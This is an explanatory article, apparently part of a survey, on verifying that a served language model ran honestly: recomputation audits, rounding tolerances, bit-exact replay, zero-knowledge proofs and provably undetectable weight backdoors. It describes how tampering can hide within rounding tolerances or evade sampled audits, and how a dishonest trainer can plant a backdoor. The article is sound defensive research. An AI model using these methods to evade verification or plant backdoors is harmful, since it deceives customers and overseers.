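Rechecking a language model's output takes less computing time than generating it. A model normally generates one token at a time, but a verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that this gives three to five times the usual throughput.

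Customers of a commercial service often can't rerun queries themselves, because the company keeps the weights secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system for these customers. For each query, the company records the activations that pass between groups of layers and sends the customer their hashes, which commit the company to those values. Later, the customer picks a group of layers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on one of the company's ordinary processors recalculates that group's output from its recorded input and reports whether the result matches the recorded output, without showing the customer the weights.

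On two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the recording made each query take 4% to 15% longer and took up 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes. Each check took 6 to 27 seconds. The system relies entirely on the trusted execution environment (TEE), which can have flaws.

Checking only one group saves time but makes a narrow attack easier to miss. Suppose a model has eight groups, and a tampered stack changes only the result of the last one. A customer who audits 1% of queries and checks one random group in each has a 0.125% chance of catching any given use of the trigger. Over 100 uses, the chance of catching at least one is about 12%, compared with 63% if the customer checks all eight groups in each audited query.

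### What can hide in the rounding

Machines that haven't been tampered with can still round numbers differently, so a verifier who rejected every mismatch would often accuse honest companies. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token. The verifier therefore has to set a tolerance, and an attacker may be able to hide a change within it.

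Karvonen and colleagues try to keep this tolerance small. Language models usually add random numbers to their logits so that their answers vary. If the company and the verifier use the same random numbers, more than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, the verifier calculates

score = highest logit − logit of the token the company reported

with the random numbers included in both. Suppose the verifier gets 7.2 for "stop", 7.1 for "halt" and 1.5 for "go". If the company reported "halt", the score is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it reported "go", the score is 5.7, and rounding is a very unlikely cause.

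This method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But it averages the scores over many tokens, which works well for faults that affect every answer. A backdoor that changed one answer in 10,000 would barely change the average of a large batch, so someone looking for backdoors should also examine individual high scores. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to rare, large differences.

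The checks also have to cover how tokens are chosen. Some methods compare only the activations, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could pass these by writing any text, running the model on it and submitting the genuine activations. A stack that replaced tokens after the last layer could pass in the same way.

Most of the payloads in published attacks are far too large to be mistaken for rounding errors. The chip in HAMLOCK adds more to a logit than the largest value its designers saw on clean images. Subtler changes are harder to rule out. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports a test in which an attacker slightly altered the activations between groups of layers to change the model's prediction. When the verifier used bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, many successful changes were no larger than honest rounding errors. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors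 were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful change was clearly larger than these errors. The attacker would also have to work out the changes while the customer waited for an answer, which is difficult but perhaps not impossible.

Other systems have the same gap. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), which checks one of the main operations in a language model, treats any change within its error allowance as rounding noise. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation, which should leave an attacker less room than one generous limit on the final answer but still leaves some in every operation. Even a tiny allowance can matter, because in the near-ties that Möller and colleagues created, a difference in the last digits is enough to change the label.

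### Removing the tolerance

The tolerance would be unnecessary if a verifier could reproduce every bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this is often possible with ordinary software. Repeated runs gave identical results as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Two GPUs of the same model in different data centres also gave identical results. The exceptions were some routines for models with integer weights, because these routines add up partial results in whatever order they finish.

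The batch size is the only one of these conditions that changes constantly while a service is running. One solution is to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU, so that they give the same result at any batch size. According to Cankaya, an earlier set of such kernels reduced throughput by about 20%, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. Cankaya proposes instead to leave the kernels unchanged and record the batch size, which means storing one extra number each time the model runs.

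AI systems now write many GPU kernels, and the usual tests for these kernels don't check whether results depend on the batch. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found this dependence in 19 of 83 published AI-generated kernels. They then added a check that rejected such kernels and told the AI why. The share that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the new kernels kept 91.8% of the original speed gain.

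Exact matching conflicts with the advice to use an independent machine. To reproduce every bit, the verifier normally needs the same GPU model and libraries, which may contain the same backdoor. Cankaya avoids this problem with a program that imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor, including each rounding step. The program predicted the exact results of calculations on four Nvidia GPU models, and Cankaya also tested it on a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model.

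Part of that work could also help find a tampered operation. To imitate the GPU's circuit for exponentials, Cankaya made a table of its output for every possible 32-bit input, about 4.3 billion. An untampered circuit's outputs differ from the correctly rounded answer by at most two of the smallest possible steps, so a wildly wrong value for one input, as in Clements and Lao's attack, would be visible in the table. The table would not reveal a trojan triggered by a combination of several numbers.

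An exact match confirms that a machine produced the output that its GPU model should produce. It doesn't expose the backdoors of Möller and colleagues, in which a GPU that is working correctly gives the wrong label. To find those, the owner also has to run the query on a different kind of GPU and compare the labels, even if the logits are almost identical.

### Proving each calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it ran a model correctly without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights but keeps them hidden. Its software then expresses the network's calculation as a huge set of equations over whole numbers and produces a proof that all of them hold for the committed weights. Checking the proof takes far less work than creating it. If a chip or compiler altered a result, at least one equation would fail and the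 company couldn't produce a valid proof. The customer therefore doesn't have to trust any part of the company's stack, including the chip.

The obstacle is the time and computation these proofs require. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion, not counting the time for the commitments. At zkLLM's rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, from 2026, still estimates that such systems use up to thousands of times the resources needed to run the model normally.

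Newer proposals prove less. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits a random sample of requests, so the sampling formula applies to it too. For those requests, the company proves how far its answers are from those of the model it claims to run, instead of proving every step exactly. This allows for an honest company's rounding errors, but it means the check must again accept answers within a tolerance. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a lighter way to verify language models, and the attacks it considers explicitly include malicious code in the software that runs the model.

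### When the backdoor is in the weights

Recomputation and proofs can establish that a stack ran the model it was given. If the model's weights contain a backdoor, a stack with no backdoor of its own will still run the one in the weights. The owner then has to examine the model itself, and mathematicians have proved that this can fail to find the backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir published the first such result in 2022. They assumed, as nearly all cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs can detect. They also constructed backdoors that are undetectable to defenders who can read every weight, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

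Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to a class of deep networks. The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, W, which training never changes. It turns n input numbers into a smaller number, m. An honest trainer draws W at random. A dishonest one first picks a secret list of whole numbers, z, and then draws W so that W·z is almost zero. For any input x,

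W·(x + z) = W·x + W·z ≈ W·x

The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the network gives nearly the same output. For example, if one row of W is (0.62, −1.31, 0.70) and z is (1, 1, 1), adding z to any input changes that row's result by only 0.01. In a test with pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot in this way. The network's output for the original picture was much closer to its output for the altered picture than to its output for another ankle boot.

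This backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs as alike, which could let an attacker disguise one as the other. It doesn't force the network to give any input a label the attacker chose.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the honest and dishonest ways of drawing W produce almost the same distribution of tables. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n), so when n is much larger than m, no test can reliably tell the two apart, however much computing power the defender has. Finding z would not prove that W was drawn dishonestly, because honest tables also have such lists. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing one, since under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can, in a reasonable time, compute one that works nearly as well.

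The proof applies only if the first layer stays random, the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Most commercial networks train their first layer, so the proof doesn't cover them. An owner who hires someone to train a network that meets these conditions could block the attack by supplying the random numbers for W. Someone who downloads a finished network can't do that, and running the network on a fully verified stack doesn't remove the backdoor.
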